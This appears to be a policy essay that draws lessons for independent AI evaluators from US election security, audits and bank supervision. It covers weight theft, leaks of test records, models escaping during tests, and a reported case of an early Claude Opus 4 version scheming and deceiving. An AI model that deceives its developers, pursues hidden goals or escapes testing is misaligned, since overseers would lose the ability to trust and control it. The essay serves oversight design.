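The Senate Intelligence Committee wrote that America's decentralised election system "can be a strength from a cybersecurity perspective". It also found that Russia had exploited the "seams" between the federal government and the states. Federal intelligence agencies knew the most about Russia but had little authority to look inside American computer networks, and the state and local officials who controlled the networks did not know that a foreign government was attacking them.

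On a call on 15 August 2016, the secretary of homeland security told state election officials that he knew of no specific or credible threat to the election system. Illinois had shut down its database a month earlier. Three days after the call, the FBI sent states a list of suspicious internet addresses without mentioning Russia. The technicians who received the list saw a few more addresses among the thousands that constantly probed their systems, and very few passed the warning to election officials.

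Many election officials did not learn that Russia was responsible until June 2017, when they heard it from the press or at a public hearing. DHS had notified the owners of the affected computers, who often did not work in elections. Some states had issued press releases saying that they were not among the 21 states.

State officials' distrust of the federal government made the problem worse. In 2016, when the secretary suggested classing election systems as critical infrastructure, which would give them priority for federal help, officials in several states feared a federal takeover. This made them slower to accept help against an attacker that no state could match alone. Their fear looks less unreasonable after the administration's attempts to gain control over elections before the 2026 midterms.

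### Close contests and weak offices

Having many offices gives the best protection when an attacker has to break into a lot of them. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2016, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that any one voting machine was fairly vulnerable, but he thought secretly changing enough votes to alter the outcome would be "incredibly difficult". A DHS official added that the variety of equipment and the checks on results would make such an attack hard to hide.

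In a close race, however, an attacker may need to change the count at only one office. Suppose that hackers target 20 offices, with an independent 5 per cent chance of success at each. If they need to succeed at ten, their chance is about one in 90 million. If any one office is enough, their chance is 64 per cent.

Mistakes happen in strong and weak offices alike, but an attacker can look for the weakest office that could change the result. One state official told the committee that the worry was a part-time registrar, not the larger counties. The registrar was also the town's attorney and accountant and worked out of a 17th-century jail.

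Wyden argued that the security of American elections "hinges on its weakest links". He wanted Congress to impose minimum standards on every state, and refused to support a report whose first recommendation was to keep the states in charge. His argument does not require a national body to run elections, since a county could keep its independence and still have to use paper ballots.

Paper ballots let officials detect a change in the electronic count. In a risk-limiting audit, officials check a random sample of ballots by hand and keep checking until they have strong evidence that the announced winner won. Hackers who altered the machines would have to tamper with the paper too. The computer scientist Alex Halderman told the committee that such audits would cost less than $20 million a year nationwide. Yet as of August 2018, five states had no post-election audit and another 14 had incomplete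 ones.

If someone falsifies the weakest AI evaluator's results, others who test the same model will probably get different results, which should prompt questions. But having many evaluators gives less protection against theft than having many election offices does. A hacker who breaks into one state's voter database gets only that state's records, while one who breaks into the weakest evaluator may get the same model that all the others hold.

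Some attackers only want to cause doubt. In 2016, Daniel's working group considered a scenario in which a video showed someone hacking a single voting machine, with a false claim to have done the same thing 100,000 times. Similarly, a hacker who published one evaluator's altered results could make people distrust the other evaluators.

### A few suppliers behind many offices

Thousands of American election offices buy their voting equipment from a handful of companies. Caulfield, Coopersmith and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Voting*, calculated that Election Systems & Software (ES&S), Dominion and Hart InterCivic together held 88.8 per cent of the market, measured by registered voters, down from 92 per cent in 2014. Much of the fall came from one customer, Los Angeles County, switching from ES&S to another supplier.

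Nissenbaum's *Do Chinese-made parts pose a threat to U.S. voting machines* (2026) reports that the three largest voting-machine suppliers served around 85 per cent of registered voters by October 2026. A year earlier, Liberty Vote, a new company founded by Scott Leiendecker, had bought one of the three, Dominion. Dominion's systems were used by 27 states in 2024, according to ABC News' *Dominion Voting Systems sold to company run by former Republican election official* (2025), which also reports the sale. Liberty Vote's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) names Leiendecker as its owner. He also founded KNOWiNK, which makes the electronic poll books that staff use to check in voters. KNOWiNK has contracts in 36 states and Washington, D.C., according to the radio station KMOX.

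When Dominion was sold, election offices in 27 states acquired a new supplier on the same day without having chosen it, although no county lost any legal authority. The sale is not evidence of wrongdoing, but it shows how a single transaction can affect many formally independent offices.

Switching voting equipment suppliers is slow. EconoFact's *Election Infrastructure and the Market for Voting Technology* (2020) explains that election offices often sign contracts for 10 or 15 years, partly because one company's equipment does not work with another's. A new supplier may need two years and more than $1 million to get federal certification for one system. At the time, suppliers did not have to report security breaches or disclose foreign ownership, so a county might not have learned of a breach at its supplier.

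The Senate Intelligence Committee warned that a hostile government could have an outsized effect by compromising one or two component manufacturers. The voting machine company ES&S alone supplied equipment in 41 states, used by more than half of American voters. In the mid-2000s it installed remote access software on some of the computers that manage elections, to make technical support easier. It later admitted to Senator Ron Wyden that about 300 jurisdictions had the software. A hacker who found a flaw in the software could have tried the same attack on all of those jurisdictions.

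Market share does not measure how many votes an attacker could change, though. Two counties that buy from the same company may use different models, and most counties now have paper ballots to check. Nissenbaum reports that all three companies use some Chinese-made parts but that experts consider the risk of serious interference low. Recent intelligence assessments pointed to disinformation as the more likely threat.

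AI evaluators could become dependent in the same way. If ten of them rented computers from one cloud company, someone who broke into that company might be able to read or change all ten sets of results.

### The insider in Mesa County

Security against outsiders does not help when the person in charge lets them in. Tina Peters, the elected clerk of Mesa County, Colorado, believed the 2020 presidential election had been dishonest. In May 2021, after her office had the security cameras turned off, she let an outsider use another man's security badge to attend an update of the county's voting system. The outsider copied the hard drive of the computer that managed the county's elections.

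The state learned of the breach only in August, when passwords for the equipment appeared online, followed by copies of the hard drive. The county had to replace its equipment. In 2024, a jury convicted Peters on seven charges.

The damage to Mesa County's own elections was limited because nobody changed a vote and the state could overrule the clerk. But nearly all of Colorado's counties used Dominion's systems, so a copy taken from one office let strangers look for weaknesses in software that many others relied on. In January 2021, local officials in Coffee County, Georgia, also let a firm working for Trump's allies copy software that the whole state used.

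Mesa County's independence made the breach easier because Peters could decide who entered the room and nobody from another county was watching. In 2022, Colorado passed a law that required video surveillance of voting equipment and banned unauthorised copying of its hard drives. Counties kept their own clerks, but the clerks could not legally turn the cameras off again.

### The loss of federal security support in 2025

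Small election offices cannot each employ a team to watch for foreign hackers. After 2016 the federal government began providing some of this protection. By October 2018, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, DHS was regularly scanning the systems of 35 states, 91 local jurisdictions and eight suppliers for weaknesses. A new information-sharing centre for election offices had more than 1,000 members across all 50 states.

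These services were useful because few offices could see the whole attack. In 2016, several states did not know that hackers had scanned their systems until a similar centre, which served state and local governments in general, alerted them. An office may ignore one suspicious address, but a centre that sees the same address in 20 states has reason to warn everyone.

In early 2025 the Trump administration withdrew federal funding from the election centre, and its operator closed it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of DHS that protects these systems, also put election staff on leave. Later that year the agency stopped funding the general centre, which began to charge for membership. A large state can pay for a replacement more easily than a town with a part-time clerk, so the cuts probably did the most harm to the offices that were already weakest.

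The states' constitutional authority allowed them to refuse when the administration demanded their voter rolls, but it was no help here because it does not oblige the federal government to keep providing a service. Independent AI evaluators that relied on a government agency to protect their computers could lose that protection in the same way if they published something the government disliked.

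### How harassment can empty an office

An attacker can also disable an oversight body by driving out its staff. Since 2020, people have threatened many American election officials and published their home addresses. By some reports, up to a third of officials in some states have not returned to their posts, although the pandemic and an ageing workforce also contributed.

Rahimian and Colaresi (2025), in *Democratic Resilience and Sociotechnical Shocks*, model how such departures could spread. Each official can tolerate a certain amount of harassment and leaves when it exceeds that amount. The total stays the same, so everyone who leaves makes things worse for those who remain. If p<sub>t</sub> is the share of officials who have left by round t, then

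p<sub>t+1</sub> = F(H / (1 − p<sub>t</sub>)).

H is the harassment each official would face if nobody had left, and F gives the share of officials who cannot tolerate a given amount of harassment.

Suppose that officials' tolerances are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that H is 0.2. The 20 per cent with tolerances below 0.2 leave first. The others now face 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so another 5 per cent leave. Each round of departures is smaller than the last, and they stop when about 28 per cent have gone, because the share who have left, p, then roughly equals the level the remaining officials face, 0.2/(1 − p).

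The system has a tipping point at H = 0.25. The equation p = H/(1 − p) rearranges to p(1 − p) = H, and p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, so if H is above 0.25, everyone eventually leaves. When H is 0.24, 40 per cent of staff leave and the rest stay. When H is 0.26, departures slow down for several rounds, so that the office seems to be settling at about half its staff, and then speed up until nobody is left in round 14.

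Harassment does more damage if the attacker knows who is closest to quitting. With H at 0.2, an attacker can direct all the harassment at the least tolerant 45 per cent. Each of them faces harassment of 0.2/0.45, or about 0.45, which is enough to drive out the whole group. The attacker then moves on to the next group.

| Round | Share gone, harassment spread evenly | Share gone, harassment targeted |
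|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 2 | 25% | 72% |
| 3 | 27% | 94% |
| 4 | 27% | 100% |
| Eventually | 28% | 100% |

Rahimian and Colaresi also consider how vacancies are filled. If new recruits make up for half of the lost capacity, the tipping point doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. If the recruits instead sympathise with the harassers and add to the harassment, by an amount equal to half the share of posts that have become vacant, the tipping point falls to about 0.06. Harassment can therefore help to put someone like Peters in charge of an office.

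The model is theoretical and has not been fitted to data on real offices. In the model, harassers redirect their abuse when someone leaves, but in practice some may lose interest once they have driven out a particular person. Colleagues may also support one another more as the pressure grows. The exact tipping point depends on how tolerances are distributed, which nobody has measured. Still, the model gives a good reason to replace people quickly and not to assume that slower departures mean the danger has passed.

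Separate offices can keep a collapse from spreading, since the threats that make one county's staff resign do not necessarily move on to the next county. But a small office has fewer people to share the abuse. If two members of a six-person AI evaluation team leave, each of the remaining four faces 50% more. A national institute with hundreds of staff could absorb the same campaign more easily and afford lawyers and security for the people it named. However, a single well-known institute would be the obvious target for everyone angry about AI oversight, and nobody could take over its work if its staff resigned.

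### What AI evaluators have worth stealing

The most valuable thing an evaluator could hold is a model's weights, the numbers produced in training that make the model work. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's permission and remove its safeguards. An evaluator's reports can also be dangerous. To prove that a model helps with a biological weapon, testers may have to record their questions and the model's answers, and a thief could use those records without access to the model.

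Adding evaluators therefore makes missed dangers less likely but leaks more likely. In the earlier example of evaluators sharing a faulty benchmark, adding a second evaluator with a veto cut the chance of missing a danger from 20 to 7.4 per cent. If each evaluator has a 5 per cent chance of a break-in, adding the second also raises the chance of a leak from 5 to 10 per cent. Going from two evaluators to five lowers the chance of a miss only slightly, to 5 per cent, but raises the chance of a leak to 23 per cent. If a leak would do as much harm as a missed danger, it is worth adding a second evaluator but not another three.

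Evaluators can avoid much of this risk by testing a model on the developer's computers instead of keeping a copy. The weights then stay in one place however many organisations run tests. The METR staff at Anthropic already use company equipment. But the developer can watch the tests and cut off access, so this added security may reduce the evaluators' independence somewhat.

Using the developer's computers does less to prevent leaks by insiders, because that risk depends on how many people have access. If each tester has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking a secret, the chance of a leak is 5 per cent for a team of ten and 22 per cent for 50 testers, whether they work in five separate teams or for a single regulator. An evaluator could reduce the risk by letting most of its staff run tests but only two or three see the most dangerous results.

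A model that escapes from even one test can also cause harm. In 2026 models reached real systems during tests run by several organisations, including developers and Britain's AI Security Institute. If different evaluators took turns using a few well-protected testing sites, there would be fewer places where that could happen. They could still design their own tests and publish their own conclusions. But anyone who controlled a shared site could falsify the results of everyone who used it, so the evaluators would need to repeat some of the less dangerous tests elsewhere.

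### Who should know about a dangerous finding

Keeping a finding secret has drawbacks as well. In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages and bank transfers. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. They said they had restricted access to the findings, but did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody could assume such discoveries would stay inside one country or a few companies.

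Goldwasser's point affects how much protection secrecy can offer. If nobody else could discover a weakness, sharing it with five bodies instead of one would raise the chance of a leak from 5 to 23 per cent. If there is instead a 50 per cent chance that someone else will find it independently within a year, the chance that it gets out is 52 per cent with one holder and 61 per cent with five. Sharing then adds about half as much risk as in the first case, and there is more reason to promptly tell the people who could fix the weakness.

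The 2016 warnings failed partly because federal agencies left out the reason for concern to protect their sources. By August 2018, DHS had given 92 officials security clearances so it could explain future threats to them. Governments could likewise clear a few people at each AI evaluator in advance. If one evaluator then found a dangerous ability in a model, it could tell the cleared people at the others what to look for on the same day, without sending the details to their whole staff.

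## What inconsistency costs

Evaluators who learn of a dangerous ability on the same day may still disagree about how serious it is. These disagreements become more common as the number of oversight bodies grows. As a result, similar cases may be treated differently, a company may have to do the same work several times, and officials may receive assessments that conflict too much to act on.

### Counting the same ballot differently

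The best-known ruling on unequal treatment by local offices decided the 2000 US presidential election. After a machine recount, George W. Bush led Al Gore in Florida by 327 votes. The state's supreme court then ordered counties to hand-check the ballots on which machines had found no vote for president. A ballot counted if it gave a "clear indication of the intent of the voter", but nobody had defined what counted as a clear indication on a punch card.

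A voter using a punch card pushes out a small piece of paper called a chad, which sometimes stays attached. Ohio State University's *Bush v. Gore and equal protection* (2020) explains that some places counted a vote only if light could pass through the hole, while others accepted a dent. The same mark could therefore count as a vote in one place but not in another. Even within a county, recount teams applied different standards.

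Seven of the nine Supreme Court justices found that this violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Justia's *Bush v. Gore, 531 U.S. 98 (2000)*. Five of them ended the recount because they thought no time remained to do it properly. The other two would have let Florida write uniform rules and continue the recount. The majority accepted that no exact rule can determine whether a witness is honest, but thought the state could write one for interpreting marks on a ballot card.

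The Court limited its ruling to "the present circumstances" and left open whether counties could use different voting machines or opening hours. Lower courts have since applied the ruling to other ballot-counting rules, including those for matching signatures.

The Court's distinction between cards and witnesses is useful for AI. Evaluators can agree in advance how to score a model's instructions for making a nerve agent, because a chemist can check whether each step would work. Deciding whether a model meant to deceive its developer is more like judging a witness.

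### Rejected ballots under one state's law

Detailed rules do not remove all inconsistency. Washington State votes by mail, and county staff compare the signature on each envelope with one on file. State law requires them to compare features such as the proportions and spacing of letters, as *Patterns and Trends in Rejected Mailed Ballots in Washington State* (Allard, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes. One distinctive feature is not enough for a match.

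The Washington State Auditor's *Evaluating Washington's Ballot Rejection Rates* (2022) examined the 2020 general election. Counties rejected 0.72 per cent of about 4.2 million ballots, excluding late ones. The rate ranged from 0.04 per cent in Columbia County, which has only a few thousand residents, to 1.50 per cent in Franklin County. Some of the variation came from differences between voters, since younger people's ballots were rejected more often. But after allowing for age, race, education and income, the auditor estimated that some counties were still four to seven times as likely to reject a ballot as others.

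The auditor's staff also reviewed more than 7,200 signatures and estimated that 98.7 per cent of the counties' decisions were appropriate. This offers only limited reassurance about consistency, because most signatures are easy to accept. If one county rejects 15 ballots in 1,000 and another rejects three, they may disagree about only 12 in 1,000, but the first rejects five times as many.

Counties with low rejection rates were more willing to accept doubtful signatures. Some reviewers looked for at least three similarities, while others could not say how many they needed. Experienced state employees also disagreed with one another. Rejection rates also depended on how many challenged ballots voters corrected. Among the ten counties the auditor studied closely, those with low rates got voters to correct 65 per cent of challenged ballots, compared with 50 per cent in the others.

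Pennsylvania law does not say whether counties may let voters correct mistakes on a mail ballot's envelope, such as a missing date, so policies differ. In 2024, 38 counties allowed corrections in some form and 26 did not. Votebeat's *Pennsylvania’s varied ‘curing’ policies affect voters’ chances of getting their ballot counted* (2025) found that counties allowing corrections rejected an average of 0.49 per cent of mail ballots for voters' errors, compared with 0.59 per cent in counties that did not. The difference is one ballot in a thousand, and some of it may have other causes, because counties chose their own policies.

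Pennsylvania's legislature could end this inconsistency by passing a law that allowed or banned corrections. James found that central orders made British election services more uniform, and those orders mostly concerned similarly simple matters, such as how many ballot papers to print. Washington's differences over signatures are harder to remove because its counties already share a rule and some training.

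### Two examiners for the same bank

Each county handles different voters' ballots, so it is hard to be sure that the officials cause the difference. American bank supervision allows a better comparison because federal and state examiners take turns inspecting the same bank. The federal examiner comes from either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

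The rotation applies to most state-licensed banks in good condition. The two examiners alternate every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks, so a bank cannot choose the more lenient one. Both rate banks on the same scale, from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one in severe trouble. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014) compared their ratings from 1996 to 2010.

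| Banks examined in turn by | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve and states | 73% | 35% |
| FDIC and states | 60% | 46% |
| All banks in the rotation | 62% | 45% |

If federal and state examiners had applied the same standards, every figure would have been close to 50 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues say federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, but the overall figures, 62 and 38 per cent, give a ratio of about 1.6. State examiners also partly reversed the downgrades, so a bank's average rating tended to worsen after a federal visit and improve after a state one. The gap was widest in ratings of management, which leave the most room for judgement.

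Under the stricter federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital against losses. Some banks began adjusting their accounts in the six months before federal examiners arrived, so the ratings may understate the gap in strictness. The study found no sign that federal supervision reduced lending growth.

Agarwal and colleagues checked whether banks fared worse under lenient examiners, since a stricter examiner is not necessarily a better one. States whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures, and banks in those states had repaid less of the government money they received in the 2008 financial crisis. A bank was 40 per cent more likely to become a "problem bank" later if the past gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger.

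The result for individual banks is weaker than it looks. A problem bank is one that the same agencies rate 4 or 5, so a harsh federal examiner could produce both the gap and the later label. Failures are a more independent measure. But a weak local economy could cause banks to fail and also make state examiners more lenient, so the link does not prove that leniency caused the failures.

### Why the state examiners were more lenient

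Local economic conditions had the strongest effect on the gap between state and federal ratings, which was about 50 per cent wider when unemployment was one standard deviation higher. State officials may have been most lenient when banks were most likely to be in trouble, because they worried that a harsh rating would lead to job losses or make it harder for local firms to borrow.

State examiners were also closer to the federal standard where they had more experience and where their department spent more of its budget on training. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

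Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. Fewer examiners moved to the financial industry in the more lenient states. But the study also used such moves as a sign of skill, on the theory that banks hire good examiners. If skilled examiners are both stricter and easier to employ, their moves could hide some leniency by other examiners who hoped for a job.

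State examiners were also more lenient with larger banks, which pay them higher fees. That could be favouritism, which the German authorities also seem to have shown large banks before the euro-area reform. But the examiners may instead have been lenient because large banks employ more local people, or because they are harder to understand.

### The state regulators' objections

An earlier version of the study, by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), suggested that banks might have captured their state regulators. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012), the state regulators' professional association, called this conclusion unsubstantiated and insulting. The later version's finding on jobs in banking partly supports the association's objection.

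CSBS also objected that state and federal examiners work together. They share findings throughout the year, and in a joint examination they agree on the rating, whichever agency leads. But cooperation would normally make their ratings more alike, so it does not explain why federal examiners were stricter. The result also held when Agarwal and colleagues left out the larger FDIC-supervised banks, which have joint examinations.

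The association's strongest argument was that a harsher rating is not necessarily correct. Examiners have to use judgement, and a state official may understand a local downturn better than a federal examiner with a national view. CSBS described the relationship between the two as a "productive tension" that protects against supervision that is too lax or too zealous.

The history of the rotation partly supports this defence of having two regulators. Before it began, many banks faced both federal and state examiners in the same period. In 1994, Congress encouraged the agencies to alternate to reduce the burden on banks. Agarwal and colleagues compared banks before and after the change with similar banks under other regulators. Costs fell relative to income at the banks that moved to alternating examinations, but their ratings became more lenient, so the duplicated examinations had made supervision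 stricter as well as more expensive.

Rotation also exposed the leniency, because a bank supervised only by its state would have had no federal rating to compare with the state's.

### Complying with several laws for one AI model

A company that sells one AI model worldwide may have to satisfy several governments. California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's AI Act already apply to the largest developers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027 with amendments that bring it closer to California's law.

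| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing operations used in training | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | More than 10<sup>25</sup> for the strictest duties |
| Main safety duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework | Test the model, reduce serious risks and keep documents for the AI Office |
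| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and injures someone, but nobody else is in immediate danger. The developer has 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California, and the EU's code also allows 15 days for a serious injury. It can meet all three deadlines by reporting to all of them within 72 hours. It can also use much of the same testing and documentation for all three governments. The extra work is mostly legal and administrative, but it would become much more expensive if each government demanded its own tests or if their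 rules conflicted.

Estimates of compliance costs often come from people with an interest in the answer. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, estimated that the EU's proposed AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. It drew on a study commissioned by the European Commission, which had proposed the law. Researchers behind that study replied that the think tank had misused their figures, partly by applying costs meant for firms without suitable safeguards. Both estimates predate the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and neither separates out the cost of obeying several governments.

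In SIEPR's *Fixing the Fracture*, Amit Seru, one of Agarwal's co-authors, argues for less overlap between bank regulators and cites a rise in compliance costs of nearly $50 billion a year since 2008. But that figure covers new regulation in general, so it cannot show how much money merging two regulators would save.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration argues that AI companies should not have to follow a different law in each state. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt since then to override those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can erase a state's law. Congress has a much stronger claim to that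 power, because valid federal laws override conflicting state ones.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI bill. It would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. They would also face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

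The draft drew opposition from House Democrats within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

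A federal law like this would save developers some work in the United States, but they would still have to comply with the EU's Act. It would also remove the states as a backup. If a later administration neglected the federal audits, California and New York could not enforce their own rules on model development until the three years ended.

### Conflicting verdicts on a model

Evaluators have already reached different conclusions about different versions of the same AI model. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against releasing it, even within Anthropic. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May after its own assessment found no serious hidden scheming in the final version.

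The two organisations had tested different versions. Anthropic said the early version was too willing to follow harmful instructions and later training had largely fixed this. Apollo had not tested the final version for the release assessment, so readers could not tell whether doing so would have changed Apollo's advice. The difference in versions is a good explanation for the conflict, but only a second test by Apollo could have confirmed it.

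Differences in access can also produce conflicting verdicts, as happened with the four teams that looked for a hidden goal in Anthropic's model. To find out whether evaluators differ in judgement instead, someone could have them separately score the same records of a model's behaviour. Washington's auditor did much the same by having several reviewers judge the same signatures.

An official who does not know why two evaluators disagree may learn little from their verdicts. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and each evaluator passes 20 per cent of dangerous models and objects to 10 per cent of safe ones. If their errors are independent, the chance that a model is dangerous depends on their verdicts as follows.

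| Verdicts | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| None yet | 10% |
| Two passes | 0.5% |
| One pass and one objection | 16% |
| One objection, with no second test | 47% |
| Two objections | 88% |

If one evaluator passes the model and another fails it, the official's estimate of the chance that it is dangerous rises only slightly, to 16 per cent. But if the evaluator that passed the model had no way of detecting the danger, its verdict should not count, and the chance is 47 per cent. Evaluators therefore need to publish what they could examine as well as what they concluded.

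Mixed signals can also delay action. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, collapsed in 2008. The federal Office of Thrift Supervision supervised it, and the FDIC had backup authority. A congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on delays caused by inconsistent oversight. CSBS points out that policy had severely limited the FDIC's use of its backup authority. The disagreement between the two regulators was therefore harmful partly because the FDIC had too little power to act on its own view.

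### Learning from variation

When local offices can work differently, they can also try new methods. Officials in Benton County, Washington, told the state auditor that fewer voters forgot to sign after the county printed their names on the return envelopes. Neighbouring Klickitat County reported a similar improvement after reminding particular groups to vote early. Both counties were describing their own results, without a comparison group, but other counties could test both ideas cheaply.

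Pennsylvania's inconsistent policy likewise let Votebeat estimate how many ballots a chance to correct mistakes might save. If every county had banned corrections, Votebeat would have had nothing to compare. But the inconsistency also meant that some voters in the stricter counties lost their votes over mistakes that a neighbouring county would have let them fix.

AI laws could provide similar evidence. If New York's 72-hour deadline produces reports too hurried to be useful, or California's 15 days proves too slow, each state can learn from the other. But someone has to compare the results, and serious incidents may be too rare to give a clear answer. An experiment with weaker rules could also harm people outside the state that tried it, because developers release their models worldwide. States can therefore experiment more safely with deadlines and report formats than with whether to require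 safety testing.

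## What independent bodies still need in common

States can learn from one another's reporting deadlines only if somebody collects and compares the incident reports. Independent oversight bodies also need minimum standards, a way to check each other's results, and someone to make the final decision. Companies and governments can try to capture whoever does this shared work, even if all other oversight is spread across many bodies.

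### Minimum standards and incident reports

Hackers can target the election office with the weakest security, and an AI company may be able to choose the evaluator with the weakest tests. A common minimum standard limits what either gains from that choice. But companies can lobby whoever sets the standard to keep it low, and a government can use it to disrupt the offices that rely on it. In March 2025, President Trump ordered the Election Assistance Commission to decertify current voting systems (Brennan Center, *How State Legislators Can Protect Election Integrity and Security*, 2026). Some states' laws require federal certification, so decertification could have disrupted many election offices at once.

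A legislature can reduce this risk by writing the minimum standard into law and letting each evaluator go beyond it. An agency would then need the legislature's agreement to weaken that standard.

Independent bodies need a shared place to send incident reports, but whoever funds it can weaken it. After the federal government stopped funding the election security centre in 2025, some of its services continued only for a limited number of offices that paid for membership. The Office of Senator Padilla (2026) complained that the centre could no longer warn poorer communities that had not joined. The federal cybersecurity agency also abandoned the Election Day situation room it had used to share information about threats with states, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Elections Face Security Test as DHS Cuts Local Support* (2025).

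AI companies could also distort a shared record by leaving incidents out. If they had to send the same report to several governments at once, no single government could suppress it. Funding from several governments would make the body that collects the reports harder to close.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

Risk-limiting audits let election officials check a result without trusting the people who produced it. In the most efficient kind, officials compare each randomly drawn paper ballot with the machine's record of it. If the evidence for the reported winner never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand.

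According to Appel and Stark's *Evidence-Based Elections* (2020), an audit with a 5 per cent risk limit has at least a 95 per cent chance of correcting the result if the reported winner did not really win. The audit cannot overturn a correct result, provided the paper ballots are trustworthy.

Suppose a machine counts 100,000 ballots and reports that one candidate won by 51,000 votes to 49,000, a margin of 2 per cent. If that candidate did not win, the machine's errors must have shifted the margin by at least 2,000 votes. A misread ballot can shift it by at most two votes, by giving the loser's vote to the winner, so at least 1,000 ballots, or 1 per cent, must have been misread. The chance of drawing 299 ballots at random without finding a misread one is then at most 0.99<sup>299</sup>, just under 5 per cent.

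The method that many American audits use adds a small allowance, so that one serious misreading does not force a full hand count. Mark Lindeman and Philip Stark published it in 2012, and Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Indian Elections*, set out the formula. At a 5 per cent risk limit, it works out at roughly

n = (6.2 + 1.4a + 6.8b) / m.

Here n is the number of ballots to check, and m is the margin as a share of all ballots. The variable a is the number of sampled ballots on which the machine's error helped the winner by one vote, and b is the number on which it helped by two. Errors that hurt the winner let the audit stop slightly sooner.

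With no errors, a 2 per cent margin requires 310 ballots (6.2/0.02). The more exact formula in *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, a set of course notes, also gives 310. Each one-vote error adds about 70 ballots and each two-vote error about 340. The number of ballots cast makes no difference, so 310 would be enough for a town or a large state. Glazer, Spertus and Stark (2020) calculate in *More style, less work* that a 10 per cent margin needs only 64 ballots, even allowing for an occasional machine error.

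Observers have to know that nobody rigged the random selection or changed the rules halfway through, but they don't have to trust the local clerk, the machine's manufacturer or its software. Colorado's officials roll ten-sided dice in public to start the selection. Mohanty and colleagues recommend setting the risk limit in law, so that auditors cannot relax it for a particular contest.

### What the audit needs

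State laws in Colorado, Georgia, Nevada, Rhode Island and Virginia require a risk-limiting audit after each election, according to the Brennan Center.

Auditors have to check many more ballots when records are poor. Georgia's 2022 audit counted more than 231,000 ballot cards, but Stark (2023) calculates that about 1,300 would have been enough with a method that uses more detailed records. If a machine keeps no record of individual ballots, auditors can still sample the paper to see who is ahead, but at a 2 per cent margin they would need about 15,000 ballots on average.

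Paper ballots that record the wrong votes are a worse problem, because no audit can correct them. Some voters choose candidates on a touchscreen machine that prints their ballot. In an experiment that Appel and Stark cite, researchers programmed the machines to change one vote on every printed ballot, and only 7 per cent of voters noticed. If a hacked machine changed 5 per cent of votes in a real election, about one voter in 285 would complain, and none could prove what they had pressed. A perfect hand count of those ballots would confirm the wrong winner. Appel and Stark therefore prefer ballots that voters mark by hand, along with a separate check that officials have kept every ballot safe.

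Local offices also need shared rules to audit a contest that crosses their borders. Suppose a candidate leads by 20 per cent in one county but by only 1 per cent statewide. Based on the county margin, auditors would check 31 ballots, but the statewide margin requires 620 across the state. Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues (2018) found in *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* that Colorado's software treated every contest as if it lay within one county. Some counties also had older machines that could not match records to ballots. The researchers recommended auditing those counties separately from the others and combining the results by a rule agreed beforehand.

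Combining independent audits can save work. Suppose a party reportedly won 300 of the 543 seats in India's lower house, where 272 make a majority. The reported majority can be wrong only if at least 29 of those results are wrong. Under the method Mohanty and colleagues propose, each of the 300 local audits could accept a risk of about 27 per cent, and the risk for the national result would still be at most 5 per cent. In a constituency with a 2 per cent margin, the sample would fall from 310 ballots to about 140. This works only if each constituency draws its own random sample.

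### An equivalent for AI tests

An AI evaluator could keep a complete record of its tests, which would serve the same purpose as the paper ballots. Inspect, the testing software published by Britain's AI Security Institute, already saves a log of each run, including the model's answers and scores. If an evaluator reported that a model gave no dangerous help in 10,000 test conversations, but had misjudged at least 100 of them, a second team reading 299 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a mistake.

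The second team would also need to know that the record was complete. Election officials compare the number of ballots with the number of people who signed in to vote. Similarly, the developer's servers could provide a separate count of the test conversations, which would show whether the evaluator had left any out.

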